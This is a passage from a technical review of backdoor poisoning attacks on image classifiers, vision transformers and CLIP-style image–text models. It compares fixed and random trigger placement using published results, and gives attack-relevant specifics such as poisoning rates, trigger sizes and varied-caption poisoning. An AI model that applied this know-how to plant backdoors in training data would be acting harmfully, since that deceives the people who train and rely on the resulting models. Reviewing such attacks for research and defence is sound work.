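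Random placement also weakens the learned response to a checkerboard more than to a white square. Each pixel away from the border lies under nine possible patch positions. A white square raises the pixel's weight in all nine, while a checkerboard raises it in five and lowers it in four, so the changes nearly cancel. After training on 500 randomly placed patches, a new white square scores 45 on average and a new checkerboard 0.56. With fixed placement, either patch would score 4,500 at its trained position. A checkerboard is therefore a poor randomly placed trigger for a model with separate weights for each position, but this cancellation doesn't occur with a filter shared across positions.

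Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version of this comparison in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*. Their artificial images consist of k blocks with d numbers each. One randomly chosen block contains a noisy signal whose sign determines the label, and the others contain only noise. A network with a separate filter for each block needs a number of training images that grows at least as fast as k × d, while a network with a shared filter can learn from a number that grows roughly as k + d. For 100 blocks of nine numbers, these expressions give 900 and 109, but they leave out constants, so they are not actual image counts. A fully connected network, which must also learn where the blocks are, needs at least on the order of k² × d images. Unlike in a poisoned dataset, every image in this task carries the signal, but weight sharing helps for the same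 reason.

### Tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer's tiles are called tokens and often measure 16×16 pixels. The transformer multiplies the pixels of every token by the same matrix and adds a position embedding, a list of numbers specific to that place in the grid:

token vector = matrix × pixels + position embedding

Attention layers then let each token take in information from the others, weighted by how well their vectors match. The shared matrix favours the broad rule, which responds to the trigger anywhere in the image, because it treats a trigger the same way in every token. With position embeddings, the network can also learn the narrow rule, which responds to the trigger only in certain positions.

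Sharing works fully only when the trigger sits at the same offset within its token. A 16×16 patch has 43,681 possible positions in a 224×224 image. It fills exactly one token in 196 of them, straddles two in 5,460, and straddles four in the remaining 38,025, or 87%. A patch flush with the corner of the image is aligned with a token, but a randomly placed one almost never is. The matrix receives different fragments of the patch for each alignment, so random placement gives the network more versions to learn.

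Adversarial patches, which work on untampered models, show how much alignment can matter. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that such a patch remained highly effective when moved to fill another token exactly but lost its effect when it was one pixel off. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) treats this as a practical weakness and looks for patches that tolerate misalignment. In *Patch-Fool* (2022), a perturbation computed for the central token worked better on nearby tokens than on distant ones. But a backdoored network learns its trigger during training, so it could be more tolerant of changes in position.

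There is less evidence on backdoors. *TrojViT* (2022) compares two triggers that should work about equally well on a convolutional network, finds a very large difference between them on a transformer, and relates that difference to their position. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) uses a trigger much smaller than a token and reports that the attack succeeds more often when the trigger is near the middle of a token than at its edges, even when the training triggers were only in the tokens' corners.

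Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, tested most directly whether a trigger still works when moved to another token. They fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on ImageNet with a token-sized trigger in the centre, then tried it in all 196 tokens. An opaque trigger had an average ASR of 99.30%, and a fainter one, added to the pixels, reached 79.76%, with weaker results in the corners. Strengthening the added trigger raised the average from 67.01% at the lowest setting to 98.89% at the highest. This fits the formula above, since a stronger trigger contributes more to the token vector relative to the position embedding. When they trained the model with the fainter trigger at the top left, the trigger worked well only in the same row and column, so position still mattered.

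In the same study, a small convolutional network with two fully connected layers responded reliably only when the trigger was at its exact training position. Liu and colleagues attribute the contrast with the transformer to attention, but the two networks also differed in dataset, image size and pretraining. The tests also moved the trigger one pixel at a time for the convolutional network but a whole token at a time for the transformer, so the transformer was never tested with a trigger that straddled a token boundary.

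Other attacks also carry over to nearby tokens. *Megatron* (2024), a clean-label attack, kept an ASR of at least 85% when the trigger moved within an area of six tokens, and *DETOUR* (2026), which covers object detection, reports strong effects on neighbouring tokens. But Liu and colleagues also tested a token-sized BadNets trigger on ten ImageNet classes, and its ASR was 99.80% in the standard test and only 14.27% averaged over all tokens. The trigger's strength or its training position might explain the difference from their earlier result.

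### How cropping and mirroring move a fixed patch

Random cropping and mirroring, known as augmentation, vary the position of a fixed patch by an amount that depends on where the attacker puts it. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds four black pixels on every side and cuts a random 32×32 window from the resulting 40×40 image. For a 3×3 patch in the bottom-right corner, 25 of the 9 × 9 = 81 possible windows contain the whole patch, 24 cut off part of it and 32 miss it completely. In a dirty-label attack, images cropped to those 32 windows keep the target label without showing the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to learn.

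The 25 complete patches appear at 25 different positions. Mirroring half the images adds another 25 on the left, so training covers 50 of the 900 possible positions, all near the bottom corners. If the attacker puts the patch at least four pixels from every edge, all 81 crop windows contain the whole patch, and mirroring can raise the number of positions to 162. Mirroring leaves a 3×3 checkerboard unchanged but swaps black and white in a checkerboard of even width. In a transformer, cropping also shifts the patch relative to the token grid, so a patch initially aligned with the grid will often straddle tokens during training.

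None of this applies if the attacker controls the training run and stamps the patch after augmentation. Augmentation doesn't guarantee that a network ignores position, either. Islam, Kowal and colleagues moved CIFAR-100 images by up to eight pixels and found that an ordinary ResNet-18 gave the same answer 70.1% of the time. Training on pairs of different crops, with an extra loss that pushed their internal vectors together, raised that figure to 85.6% without changing accuracy. Much of the gain may come from the extra loss, so cropping alone could have a smaller effect.

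Liu and colleagues alternated the fainter trigger between two tokens during training. This raised the average ASR across the image by about 10 points for three pairs of positions, but using two opposite corners lowered it to 68.82%.

### Predictions for experiments

The theory suggests several results that experiments could confirm or refute. These are predictions, not findings:

- With the patch at its training position, fixed placement should need fewer poisoned images than random placement to reach the same ASR. The difference should be largest in networks that flatten their final maps and small in those with global pooling.
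- A backdoor trained at one position should weaken when the patch moves. A network with position-specific weights should lose a fine checkerboard sooner than a white square of the same size.
- Random placement should need more poisoned images, but the resulting backdoor should work across the image, including at positions that never appeared in training.
- Cropping and mirroring should narrow both gaps, unless the attacker stamps the patch afterwards. Training the same network with and without augmentation would test this.
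- In a vision transformer, moving an aligned patch by a whole token should do less damage than moving it by half a token, even though the patch travels twice as far.

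## Controlled experiments on classifiers trained with one patch position or many

An experimenter can test whether a backdoor depends on the patch's position by training a network with the patch in one place and then moving it. Li and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. They put a 3×3 patch of black and mid-grey pixels in the bottom-right corner of every poisoned image, then tried it at other positions in the test images and drew a heat map of the ASR. The ASR fell from 100% in the corner to below 50% two or three pixels away.

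A quarter of the training set carried the patch, so a shortage of poisoned examples can't explain the drop. Li and colleagues also cropped the training images before stamping the patch, so the network saw it at only one position.

Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, found an even sharper drop. They pasted a small picture of a butterfly into the bottom-left corner of 150 CIFAR-10 photographs of deer, labelled these as horses and trained a ResNet-18. They then pasted the butterfly onto 1,000 test photographs of deer, in four different ways:

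| Position of the butterfly at test time | Deer classified as horses |
|---|---|
| Bottom-left corner, as in training | 99.7% |
| One row higher | 47.8% |
| One column to the right | 14.4% |
| Random | 4.1% |

Shifting the butterfly by a single pixel disabled the backdoor on most of the images. Moving it sideways weakened the backdoor more than moving it up, but these figures come from one trained network, so the difference may be peculiar to that network or to the butterfly's shape. Even the 4.1% may have little to do with the backdoor, because deer and horses look alike and an unpoisoned network would also confuse some of them. Xiang and colleagues do not report how often that happens.

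An experimenter who tested only the trained corner would have reported a nearly perfect attack. *Lilith* (2026), a paper on triggers that change after training, makes this criticism of backdoor research in general. It argues that when the test reuses the exact training trigger, a high ASR may only mean that the network has memorised that trigger.

### The same butterfly in many positions

Xiang and colleagues also trained a second network with the same dataset, architecture, training settings, two classes, butterfly and number of poisoned images, but they varied the butterfly's position across the 150 poisoned images. When the butterfly appeared at random positions in the test images, this network classified 98.0% of the deer as horses, compared with 4.1% for the network trained with the butterfly only in the corner.

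The network trained with varied patch positions reached an ASR of 98.0%, only 1.7 points below what the fixed-corner network achieved in its trained corner. That difference is 17 in 1,000 deer images and, with only one network of each kind, could easily be chance. Accuracy on ordinary images was also similar, at 86.9% for varied positions and 87.2% for the fixed corner, against 88.1% without poisoning.

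The second network must also have responded to the butterfly in positions where it had never seen it. The 150 poisoned images cover at most 150 positions, which could account for an ASR of 98.0% on their own only if the patch had no more than about 153 possible positions. In a 32-pixel image, a square patch would have to be at least 21 pixels wide to have so few, but Xiang and colleagues describe the butterfly as modest in size and say that it did not cover the animal. The network had therefore learned something close to "a butterfly anywhere means horse". One could test this directly by keeping butterflies out of one part of the image during training and then placing the patch there.

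The training positions were only partly random, because Xiang and colleagues generated many candidate images with the butterfly in random places and then picked by hand those in which it looked plausible. They did not filter the test positions this way, so some test butterflies probably landed on the deer. If anything, this should have made the test harder, so it is unlikely to have inflated the 98.0%.

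The use of deer alone is a more serious limitation, since the network could have learned to respond to butterflies only in deer images. In a later experiment, Xiang and colleagues poisoned 20 images from each of the nine non-target classes, 180 in all, and the butterfly's ASR was still 95.3%. Two other patterns, a bug and a rainbow, reached 98.0% and 98.7% in the same test. For these attacks they no longer required the pattern to suit the scene, and they pasted the rainbow at random onto frogs, dogs and cats. They did not train fixed-position networks for comparison, so the evidence that fixed placement fails still comes only from the deer experiment.

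The difference between fixed and random placement is probably also larger in this comparison than it would be with data augmentation. Xiang and colleagues report random cropping, mirroring and rotation only for three other attacks in their paper, so the butterfly most likely stayed where they had put it. If a victim had cropped and mirrored the poisoned images, even the fixed-corner backdoor would probably have tolerated small shifts.

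Training with varied positions also worked for other patterns and networks. In seven further attacks with random test positions, the ASR ranged from 84.0% to 99.3%. The lowest was for a tennis ball in photographs of pets, where the training set had only 900 images and 50 poisoned ones.

### Random positions in chest radiographs

*Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) compared fixed and random placement with far more poisoned images. The study used a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs, each of which may show several of 14 diseases. The researchers put a small black square on 40% of the training images, either always in the centre or at random positions, and trained DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. The square was apparently 3×3 pixels, because the fixed-placement results match those the paper lists for that size.

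The network gives a separate probability for each disease. Nwadike and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the probability of the target disease reached a threshold, either 0.6 or 0.9, on an image without that disease. They trained each version four times and recorded the lowest and highest ASR over the epochs, the passes through the training data:

| Threshold | Fixed in the centre: lowest and highest ASR | Random: lowest and highest ASR |
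|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99.4%, 99.9% | 96.3%, 99.4% |
| 0.9 | 67.4%, 99.8% | 90.2%, 99.1% |

At its best, random placement came within a percentage point of fixed placement. The 67.4% result is poor evidence of a weakness in the fixed patch because its standard deviation over the four runs was 23.9 points.

In the control, which used clean data, the ASR peaked at 57.4% at a threshold of 0.6 and 26.8% at 0.9. A large part of the apparent success at 0.6 could therefore occur without any backdoor. The gap between the backdoor results and the control is much clearer at 0.9.

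Nwadike and colleagues conclude that the attack works regardless of the trigger's location. This holds when the network is trained with random positions, but they did not test the network trained with a central patch on images with the patch elsewhere, which is the test that the butterfly failed. They also poisoned 40% of the images, so even if random placement needs many more poisoned examples, the difference would not have shown up in the ASR.

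### Four positions, sixteen, or all of them

"Random" placement sometimes means a choice among very few positions. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, generated a new square of random pixel values for every poisoned image and put it in one of four places. The ASR was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The test triggers used the same four places, so the experiment shows that a network can learn four positions at once but doesn't show how it would respond to a trigger elsewhere.

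In another version, Salem and colleagues made every class a target and gave each its own region of the image. They drew the pixels of all the triggers from the same distribution, so the network could identify the intended class only from the trigger's location. The ASR was about 100% for every class on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images was 92%, compared with 92.4% for a clean network. This shows that convolutional networks can use position very precisely when the training labels depend on it. The corner butterfly result is more surprising, because the labels in that experiment did not require the network to use position.

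Salem and colleagues also tested more positions with a different attack, in which they trained a trigger-generating network together with the classifier. Each target class had its own kind of pattern, but all classes shared the same positions. With 8 and then 16 positions, the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed at 100%. When they allowed every position in the image, performance dropped significantly on both triggered and clean images, though they give no figures.

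The network in this attack had a much harder task than the one in the butterfly experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. It had to recognise changing patterns for all ten classes and tell the ten kinds apart wherever they appeared, while Xiang and colleagues' network had to recognise only one unchanging picture. The loss of accuracy on clean images suggests that the harder task interfered with ordinary classification. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one simple patch would fail if it could appear anywhere.

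The four-position backdoor also still worked after some movement of the trigger. Mirroring the triggered CIFAR-10 images lowered its ASR to about 93.4%, and random crops lowered it to about 89.2%. Salem and colleagues don't give the coordinates of the four places, so mirroring may have moved some triggers to another trained position. The random pixel values may also have helped, since the network could not learn to depend on one exact pattern.

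### Poisoned images that move during training

An attacker can also keep the patch in its corner and move the whole poisoned image. Li and colleagues did this with a 3×3 black-and-white patch, again in a quarter of the training images. During training they randomly mirrored each poisoned image, shrank it by up to four pixels, placed it at random within the usual 32×32 frame and filled the rest with black. They treated the clean images the same way, because otherwise the network might have learned the black border as a second trigger.

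They then changed the test images in similar ways and compared the new attack with the ordinary one. Each cell gives the ASR for VGG-19 first and for ResNet-34 second:

| Change to the test image | Ordinary poisoned images | Randomly transformed poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Mirrored | 1.1%, 0.8% | 100%, 100% |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels and shifted | 22.7%, 14.9% | 100%, 100% |
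| Shrunk by 4 pixels and shifted | 1.6%, 1.5% | 100%, 100% |

The ordinary backdoor almost stopped working when the patch was moved to the opposite corner, while the backdoor trained on transformed images worked as well as before. Mirroring and shrinking also change how the patch looks, so not all of the loss in the middle column is due to the patch's location.

The new backdoor works over a much narrower range of patch positions than readers may infer from the 100% figures. An image shrunk to 28×28 pixels fits into the frame at 5 × 5 = 25 positions, so even with mirroring, the patch only appeared near the two bottom corners. The tests stayed within this range, whereas the butterfly could appear anywhere in its tests. When Li and colleagues shrank the test images by more than four pixels, the most they had used in training, the ASR dropped steeply.

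Li and colleagues also found a case where varying the trigger during training weakened the attack. They used a faint version of the trigger from the clean-label attack by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, and poisoned a quarter of the target class, about 1,250 of the 50,000 training images. Random transformation lowered the ASR on unchanged test images from 95.6% to 86.0% for VGG-19, and from 98.7% to 96.4% for ResNet-34. The ASR fell further as they allowed larger shifts in training. They attribute this to having too few poisoned images for so many variants of the trigger. They did not test this by adding more images, but the explanation fits the theory that varied placement needs more examples. When the patch was opaque, the labels were changed and a quarter of the whole dataset was poisoned, any such need was too small to matter.

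### A patch that never appears in the training images

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash varied the patch's position while computing the poisoned images, which never show the patch. The attacker alters each pixel of a photograph from the target class by at most 16 steps out of 255, to make an existing network's internal output resemble its output for a patched photograph from another class, the source class. Each of the 5,000 rounds uses 100 source photographs with the patch in new random places. A 30×30 patch has 195 × 195 = 38,025 possible positions in a 224×224 image, so the 500,000 random placements use each position about 13 times on average.

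The victim then retrained the last layer of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to distinguish two ImageNet classes. The training set had 800 clean images of each class and 100 poisoned ones. With the patch at ten random positions on each test photograph, accuracy on the source class was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean network. Since there were only two classes, every error counts as a success for the attacker, so the ASR was 56.3%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across ten pairs of classes, compared with a baseline of 1.3%.

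That is far below the butterfly's 98.0%, although the poisoning rate was 5.9%, roughly 20 times as high. A likely reason is that the victim retrained only one layer, so the network could not develop a new detector for the patch and had to rely on features it had learned from ordinary photographs. ResNet-18 had adjusted all its layers to the butterfly. Hiding the patch is not the main reason. With visible patches and wrong labels instead, 100 poisoned images gave an ASR of 57.6%, and with 400 the visible and hidden versions reached 77.7% and 78.6%.

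More retraining weakened the hidden attack, however. In a variant whose poisoned images matched the output of an earlier layer, the ASR was 49.6% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 35.4% when the victim retrained all three fully connected layers. Every layer can learn from a visible patch, but a hidden one depends on the victim's network responding similarly to the altered photographs and the patched ones, and retraining can remove that similarity.

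The size of the patch made a large difference:

| Width of the patch in a 224-pixel image | Share of the image area | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 0.4% | 37.0% |
| 30 pixels | 1.8% | 56.3% |
| 60 pixels | 7.2% | 88.2% |

Part of the increase may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a large patch sometimes covers the object the network is supposed to recognise. Testing a clean network on images with the same 60-pixel patch would measure this effect, but the ablation reports results only for poisoned networks.

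The attack was also much weaker against many source classes. In a test with 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, the ASR was 69.3% when the attacker targeted one source class and 30.7% when the patch had to work on all the others. Chance would give 5%. The butterfly attack's ASR had fallen by less than three points when the number of source classes rose from one to nine.

In the same study, an 8×8 patch fixed in a corner of CIFAR-10 images gave an ASR of 81.8%. The researchers chose the corner because a randomly placed patch of that size could hide the whole object. The difference between 81.8% and 56.3% cannot be attributed to placement alone, because the dataset, the network and the number of poisoned images also changed.

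### Why the results differ

The number of poisoned images mattered less than where the patch appeared in them. Li and colleagues poisoned a quarter of CIFAR-10 and Xiang and colleagues about 0.3% of it, but in both cases moving the patch by at most three pixels was enough to break a fixed-position backdoor. A network trained on some 12,000 copies of a patch in one corner did not recognise it nearby, while another trained on 150 copies of a butterfly patch in different places recognised it nearly everywhere. The number matters more when the trigger is harder to learn, for example because it is faint, its pattern keeps changing, or the poisoned images keep their true labels. On MNIST, the generated triggers of Salem and colleagues needed 30% of the training data to reach a perfect ASR, or about 10% when the attacker trained the generator beforehand.

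A two-pixel shift also moves a 3×3 patch two-thirds of the way off its old location, but a 30×30 patch still covers 93% of its old area. The hidden-trigger patches were smooth as well as large. The researchers stretched a 4×4 grid of random colours to 30×30 pixels, so neighbouring pixels had nearly the same colour and a small shift changed little. The black-and-grey patch had much finer detail. A large, smooth patch would probably survive a shift of a few pixels even after training at a single position, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

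The order of stamping and cropping may explain part of the disagreement with attacks that appear less sensitive to position. Li and colleagues cropped images before stamping them, which an attacker can arrange only by controlling the training run or by planting finished images that the victim doesn't crop again. When a victim crops and mirrors images that already carry the patch, the effect resembles Li and colleagues' transformed attack. But when Salem and colleagues added mirroring, cropping and resizing to the training of their backdoors, the ASR under the same changes at test time hardly improved. Their triggers already varied in position and pattern, so there may have been less to gain.

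The effect of architecture is harder to judge, because no study in this group trained different networks on the same fixed patch and reported separate results for each shift. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the backdoor depended on the patch staying in its corner in both VGG-19 and ResNets. Position-specific weights in the final layers are a doubtful explanation, because these networks probably had none. VGG-19 halves the width and height of its feature maps five times, which reduces a 32-pixel image to a single cell, and ResNets use global average pooling.

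The cause must therefore lie in earlier layers, where strides, pooling and padding all make the output depend on exact position. Placing the patch in the corner may have made the problem worse. A filter at the edge of the image covers part of the patch together with the zeros outside the image, and responds to them as one pattern. Moving the patch inwards by one pixel breaks this pattern by putting a strip of the photograph between the two. An experimenter could test this by training one network with the butterfly in a corner and another with it in the centre, then shifting both by a pixel. If the border matters, the shift should weaken the central butterfly less.

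Some newer attacks choose trigger positions separately for each image or each stage. *DETOUR*, the attack on object detectors, distinguishes the places where the attacker inserts the trigger in training from the places where it should work later. *BadPatches* (2025) attacks vision mixture-of-experts models, which send different tiles of an image to different subnetworks. In one version, the attacker puts the trigger on the most salient 10% of tiles, so its position depends on the image. This resembles the scene-dependent positions of the butterfly, but the purpose is to influence which subnetworks process the trigger. Comparing this version with ordinary placement would therefore measure the effect of routing as well as position.

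### When the trigger's strength changes instead

A trigger can also be fainter, stronger, smaller or larger at test time than it was in training. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied such mismatches in what they call intensity in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. They note that earlier researchers commonly believed a perfect match was best for the attacker. In one of their examples, a network trained on full-intensity triggers had an ASR of 99.65% when tested at full intensity and 91.62% when tested at 0.7.

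An attacker may accept that loss of eight points because the weaker trigger is harder to detect. Lin and colleagues found that the lower intensity cut the area under the ROC curve for a detector called Scale-Up from 0.96 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A deliberate mismatch can therefore help the attacker, whereas the one-pixel shifts of the butterfly only made the attack fail.

An attacker can often make up for a weak training trigger by using a stronger one at test time, which is another way strength differs from position. When Li and colleagues darkened the grey pixels of their patch at test time, the ASR fell sharply, but brightening them did not lower it. In *Checkerboard*, after training with a single poisoned CIFAR-10 image at a strength of 10/255, a test strength of 15/255 raised the ASR from 74.41% to 95.87%. On 100 ImageNet classes, testing at 24/255 instead of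 the training strength of 16/255 raised it from 83.76% to 98.14%. Training at 12/255 and testing at 24/255 still gave 89.21%. These gains need a control, since a stronger pattern may also cause more errors in a clean network.

No change of position works in the same general way. If the backdoor responds only to a patch in the bottom-left corner, moving the patch anywhere else doesn't help. The attacker has to return it to the corner or train the classifier on more positions.

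A stronger trigger is not always better during training either. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) considers an attacker who can choose any trigger strength for the training images but has a limited strength at test time, for example because a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large. If the training trigger is very strong, the model can classify the poisoned examples easily, and they may then have less influence on what it learns. If the training trigger is too weak, it has too little effect on the model. The paper illustrates this by varying the strength of a 2×2 patch in a fixed corner, whereas Xiang and colleagues varied the butterfly's position and kept its strength constant.

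## Fixed and random placement in image–text models as poisoned examples increase

None of the classifier experiments compared fixed and random placement with different numbers of poisoned images. Carlini and Terzis did, but in models that learn from captions instead of class labels. A patch that was always in the same corner gave the stronger backdoor with fewer than about 300 poisoned images, while random placement gave the stronger one above that number. Learning from captions changes both how an attacker poisons the data and how an experimenter measures the result.

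### Training on images and captions

A contrastive image–text model has two networks, one for images and one for captions. Each network turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and training gives matching images and captions similar vectors. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

The training program takes a batch of image–caption pairs and compares every image with every caption using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It divides each similarity by an adjustable constant, the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to each of two others, and the temperature is 0.1. The program computes e^3 ≈ 20.1 for the right caption and e^1 ≈ 2.7 for each wrong one,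 so the right caption gets a probability of 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 79%. The loss is low when this probability is high. The program also does the same calculation from each caption to all the images.

Such a model has no fixed list of classes. In zero-shot classification, someone writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. Alternatively, one can train a small linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the image vectors.

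### Why the poisoned captions have to differ

When an attacker changes a label in an ordinary classifier's training data, the network can fit it only by learning to connect the image with that label. In a contrastive model, training can bring a poisoned image and its caption together by changing either the image network or the caption network, but only a change to the image network helps an attacker who wants to control how the model classifies pictures. If all the poisoned images had the same caption, training might just move that caption's vector.

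Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the patched images with many different captions for the same target, which they found by searching the training data for captions containing the target word. Most of the captions found for "basketball" fit, though some are misleading, such as a description of a hoop without a net on the side of a house. Each poisoned example also uses a different photograph, so the examples share only the patch and the target word. The word also occurs in clean pairs, which probably makes the caption network less likely to change how it represents the word.

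In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found 798 occurrences of similar birthday-cake pictures, all with the same caption, in Conceptual Captions, a public collection of about 3 million captioned web images. They trained a CLIP model on this collection and searched for a pattern that would make the model match other pictures to the cake caption. The pattern they found worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. Two similar searches for a great white shark reached only 45.37% and 13.09%, although these started from random values and the cake search started from a cake picture. Repeating one caption can evidently create an accidental backdoor for that exact caption. An attacker targeting zero-shot classification needs a backdoor that also works for other captions, because the user's caption for the target class may be worded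 differently from any in the training data.

### The attack with a fixed corner patch

Carlini and Terzis used the same dataset. Their image network was a ResNet-50 that took 224×224-pixel images, and the trigger was a 16×16-pixel checkerboard covering about 0.5% of the image. In their main backdoor test, they always placed the patch in the upper left corner, and 300 poisoned images (0.01% of the data) gave an ASR of 50% in zero-shot classification. None of the attacked models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

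The test covered three poisoning rates. The paper's text gives the lowest as 0.0005%, but its graph starts at 150 images, which is 0.005%, so the text probably has an extra zero.

A general backdoor took far more poisoned examples than an attack on one picture. An attack that made the model misclassify a single chosen image, without any patch, succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned examples. The backdoor needs more because the model has to learn to detect the patch in hundreds of different photographs and ignore everything else in them, rather than just memorise one image.

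The result also depended on how someone later used the model. A zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when a linear probe on the same image vectors was not. Carlini and Terzis did not explain why.

### Measuring the backdoor with a z-score

ASR varied so much between models that the main test needed 32 of them for each poisoning rate. One model took about 12 hours on eight graphics processors, so three rates cost roughly 10,000 GPU-hours. Testing placement in the same way would have been too expensive. Carlini and Terzis therefore introduced the backdoor z-score, which varied less and allowed them to train only eight models per setting. In words, it is

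z-score = (average similarity of triggered images − average similarity of ordinary images) / standard deviation for ordinary images

All three quantities are based on pairs of images. The first average compares the vectors of two different photographs that both carry the patch, and the second compares the vectors of two photographs without it. A high score means the patch makes the model produce similar vectors for unrelated pictures.

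The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance, the square of the standard deviation, but the text refers to standard deviations. An example in the paper shows that the standard deviation is correct. In a model with 0.01% poisoned data, ordinary images had an average similarity of about 0.1 and triggered images 0.78, a gap that Carlini and Terzis describe as five standard deviations. One standard deviation is then 0.68 / 5 = 0.136. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, far above the scores of up to 5.9 that they quote elsewhere.

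Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the highest possible score for that model is (1 − 0.1) / 0.136, or about 6.6. A score of 2.5 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.44.

The z-score measures how similar the vectors of triggered images are to one another, not how close they are to the target class, so a model that grouped them all in the wrong place would score just as well. In support of the measure, Carlini and Terzis found that the chance of two ImageNet photographs belonging to the same class rose exponentially with the similarity of their vectors. They conclude that the score directly measures ASR, which seems too strong. Their own linear-probe result shows that an attack can succeed on one kind of classifier and fail on another when the image vectors are identical, and a score computed from those vectors alone would be the same in both cases.

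*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) measured a related effect by comparing each photograph with a copy containing a faint trigger spread over the whole image. The distances it reports convert to a cosine similarity of 0.8 in a clean model and 0.19 in a poisoned one. Once the trigger was added, then, the poisoned model's output depended little on what the photograph showed. The z-score is only indirect evidence of this.

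### Eighty models at five poisoning rates

To test placement, Carlini and Terzis trained 80 models at five poisoning rates from 0.0025% to 0.05%, or 75 to 1,500 poisoned images. At each rate, they trained eight models with the patch always in the upper left corner and eight with the patch at random positions. They tested both kinds of model with the patch in the corner and with the patch at random positions.

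They expected fixed placement to do better, since a patch that is always in the same place should be easier to identify as the feature the poisoned images share. That was true only at the lower rates:

| Poisoned images | Trained with the patch in the corner | Trained with the patch at random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (0.0025%) | z-score of about 2.5 in the corner, lower elsewhere | z-score near 0 |
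| Above about 300 (0.01%) | Only slightly stronger than with 75 | Stronger than fixed placement, and equally strong wherever the test patch is |

The score near 0 also serves as a rough control. The test images for those models all contained the checkerboard, yet their vectors were hardly more alike than those of ordinary photographs. The patch therefore adds little to the score unless the model has learned to recognise it, and nearly all of the 2.5 comes from the poisoning.

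The left half of the table fits the experiments on classifiers, where moving a patch away from its training position also weakened the backdoor. The right half fits the prediction that random placement needs more examples but then works across the whole image. Random placement also overtook fixed placement even when the test patch was in the corner, which neither the theory nor the classifier experiments predicted.

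Carlini and Terzis write that random placement becomes "orders of magnitude more effective" as the number of examples grows. This could describe the growth from a z-score near 0 or an improvement in the implied ASR. It cannot describe the advantage over fixed placement in z-scores, because even the ceiling of 6.6 is less than three times fixed placement's 2.5. They did not measure ASR for random placement at any poisoning rate, so the size of its advantage in actual misclassifications is unknown.

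### What could cause the crossover

Even 1,500 randomly placed patches leave nearly all of the 43,681 possible positions unused. In the next table, the third column estimates the distance from a new random position to the nearest one in the training data. The last column gives the number of patches per cell of the 7×7 map that a ResNet-50 computes before its final layer.

| Poisoned images | Positions used, at most | Distance to the nearest used position | Patches per map cell |
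|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.17% | About 12 pixels | 1.5 |
| 300 | 0.69% | About 6 pixels | 6 |
| 1,500 | 3.4% | About 3 pixels | 31 |

At the crossover, more than 99% of the positions had never held a patch during training. The random-placement models still responded to the patch equally well in the corner and elsewhere, so they must have learned a detector that works at positions where no patch appeared in training, rather than learning each position separately.

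With 75 examples, such a detector may not develop. A new patch 8 pixels to the right of the nearest trained one and 8 pixels below it overlaps a quarter of its area. With 300 examples, a typical shift is closer to 4 pixels in each direction, and the overlap is 56%. The final layer may also matter, because CLIP's version of ResNet-50 ends with an attention layer that has position embeddings, while an ordinary ResNet ends with global average pooling. The attention layer can treat the same patch differently in different cells of the feature map, and with only one or two examples per cell, the model may not learn to connect examples across cells.

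Coverage explains why random placement starts behind and catches up, but not why it then pulls ahead. When the patch is always in the same corner, the model may learn an easier but weaker response that depends partly on the edge of the image and is just strong enough to lower the loss. Extra copies of the same arrangement would then teach it little more. Scattered patches have only the checkerboard in common, so the model would have to learn a more reliable detector. This would fit the small benefit that fixed placement got from more examples, but nobody has examined the internals of these models to check.

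Random cropping, which is part of CLIP's standard training recipe, could also produce this pattern. If a 208×208 window is cut from each 224×224 image, only one of the 289 possible windows contains the whole of a patch in the upper left corner, and on average a quarter of the patch's area remains. A randomly placed patch stays whole 85% of the time, and a patch in the centre always does. A model trained on corner patches would then learn mostly from fragments but be tested on the complete patch. The paper doesn't specify whether the patch was added before or after any cropping, so it is unclear whether this happened.

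If cropping is the cause, the experiment shows a disadvantage of corners rather than an advantage of random placement. Carlini and Terzis tried only one fixed position. Repeating the test with the patch fixed in the centre would separate the two explanations, because a central patch survives cropping but stays in the same place. If results with the central patch also improved little beyond 300 images, the variety of positions would be the more likely cause.

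They also left open how much variety in position is needed, because they compared one position with all 43,681 and tested nothing in between, although Salem and colleagues had successfully trained classifiers with 4, 8 and 16 positions. They did not test whether the backdoor would work in a part of the image kept free of patches during training.

### Three hundred images or 0.01% of the data

The crossover between fixed and random placement happened at about 300 poisoned images in a dataset of 3 million, or 0.01%. Carlini and Terzis describe it both as a number and as a share, which imply very different amounts of poisoning for an attacker of a much larger model. In a dataset of 400 million pairs, 0.01% is 40,000 images, while 300 images are 0.000075%.

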